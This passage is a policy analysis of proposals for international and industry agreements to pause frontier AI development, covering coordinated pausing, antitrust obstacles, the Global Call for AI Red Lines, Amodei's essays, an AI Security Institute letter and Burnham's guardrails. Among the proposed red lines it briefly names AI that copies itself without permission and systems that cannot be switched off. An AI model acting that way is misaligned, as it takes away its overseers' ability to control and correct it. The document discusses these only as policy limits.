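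Governments that coordinate also give up some freedom to set their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, while one that waits for proof may act too late. A common threshold makes either mistake more harmful, because every participating country makes it at once. The added harm is smaller if the threshold covers only the most serious dangers.

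### Whether developers may agree to stop together

If governments are slow, the developers could agree on a common threshold among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Evaluators test each developer's models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then analyse the danger, put safeguards in place and resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

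Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to do less. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers could seek an exemption on the grounds that a pause would make their products safer, but they would have to show that consumers benefited, that the restriction was indispensable and that it did not eliminate competition. The last condition could be hard to meet if the pause included every frontier laboratory.

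American courts may be less willing to accept safety as a reason for developers to pause together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would be making much the same argument if they justified a joint pause by saying that racing one another made them careless.

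Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of their scheme, which carry different risks under competition law. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily and relies on public pressure to make the others follow. This is the safest version without new legislation, because a company is free to slow down for its own reasons. The second is an explicit agreement to pause, which carries the most risk. In the third, the developers all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any model fails, but sharing an auditor does not make the agreement lawful. In the fourth, the law requires the pause, which avoids the problem because companies that obey the same statute have not formed a cartel.

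Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, American oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A signatory of the White House Accord can probably discuss audit standards with its rivals fairly safely, but it would want clearer legal protection if it agreed with them to postpone a training run.

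Governments can protect companies from competition law without agreeing on an international threshold. The Defense Production Act gives American companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. British ministers can exclude agreements from competition law for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did for supermarkets during the Covid pandemic. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement between companies, but for governments it is mostly a reason to write or approve abort thresholds themselves.

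### The proposals being discussed

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the most ambitious public appeal for an agreement. They urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. Possible red lines included AI that copies itself without permission and systems that people could not switch off immediately. The signatories left governments to choose the limits, the authority and the penalties. Less than four weeks before the deadline, no such agreement exists.

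Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*, September 2026). Their statements were warnings from companies and were not binding. The Council can impose sanctions on a state, but the US and China each have a veto, so it could act on AI only if neither objected.

Dario Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei's second essay, in November, added principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the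 pace of development. Embedded evaluators could supply the evidence for a stop, but Amodei has not proposed a capability level at which stopping would be compulsory.

On 29 November, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). They were also highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance. The letter describes these problems but does not set out a draft rule.

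The day after the letter, Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

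Burnham wants the G20 to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. Those on reporting and independent checks resemble laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed, so they may be the easiest to agree on. The first guardrail is much more demanding. If governments applied it literally as an abort threshold, they would have to stop every frontier model because, according to AISI's directors, nobody knows how to ensure that such a model does what people want. In practice, governments would have to decide how much misbehaviour to tolerate, and Burnham has not proposed a figure.

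Burnham's position is also incomplete at home, since British ministers lack a purpose-built power to order a model stopped. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could gain influence by greatly expanding its data centres and building on open-weight models. That would take years. For now, Britain's main asset is AISI, whose expertise Burnham has offered to other countries.

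| Proposal or agreement | Numerical limit for stopping | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty | None; compute triggers oversight | Network of safety institutes | Institutes can pause development |
| Compute-cap agreement | 10^24 FLOP for a training run | International coalition | Action by the coalition against violators |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | None | Left to governments | Called for, not specified |
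| Council of Europe convention | None | Each country | None for developers |
| UN Security Council statements | None | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord | None announced | The companies, with outside auditors | None announced |
| US–China dialogue | None | Not settled | None |
| AISI's letter | None reported | Not applicable | None |
| Amodei's essays | None | Companies at first; legislators later | Not specified |
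| Burnham's guardrails and Manchester Compact | None so far | Not settled | None proposed |

AISI may soon fill in part of the British proposal, because it has promised to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Even if those standards include a test and a pass mark, governments will still have to decide who can order a stop. The G20 works by consensus, so the US or China could block any decision. The Manchester summit is also almost a year away, and Anthropic, which plans to begin pretraining its next model in January, could finish and release it well before then.
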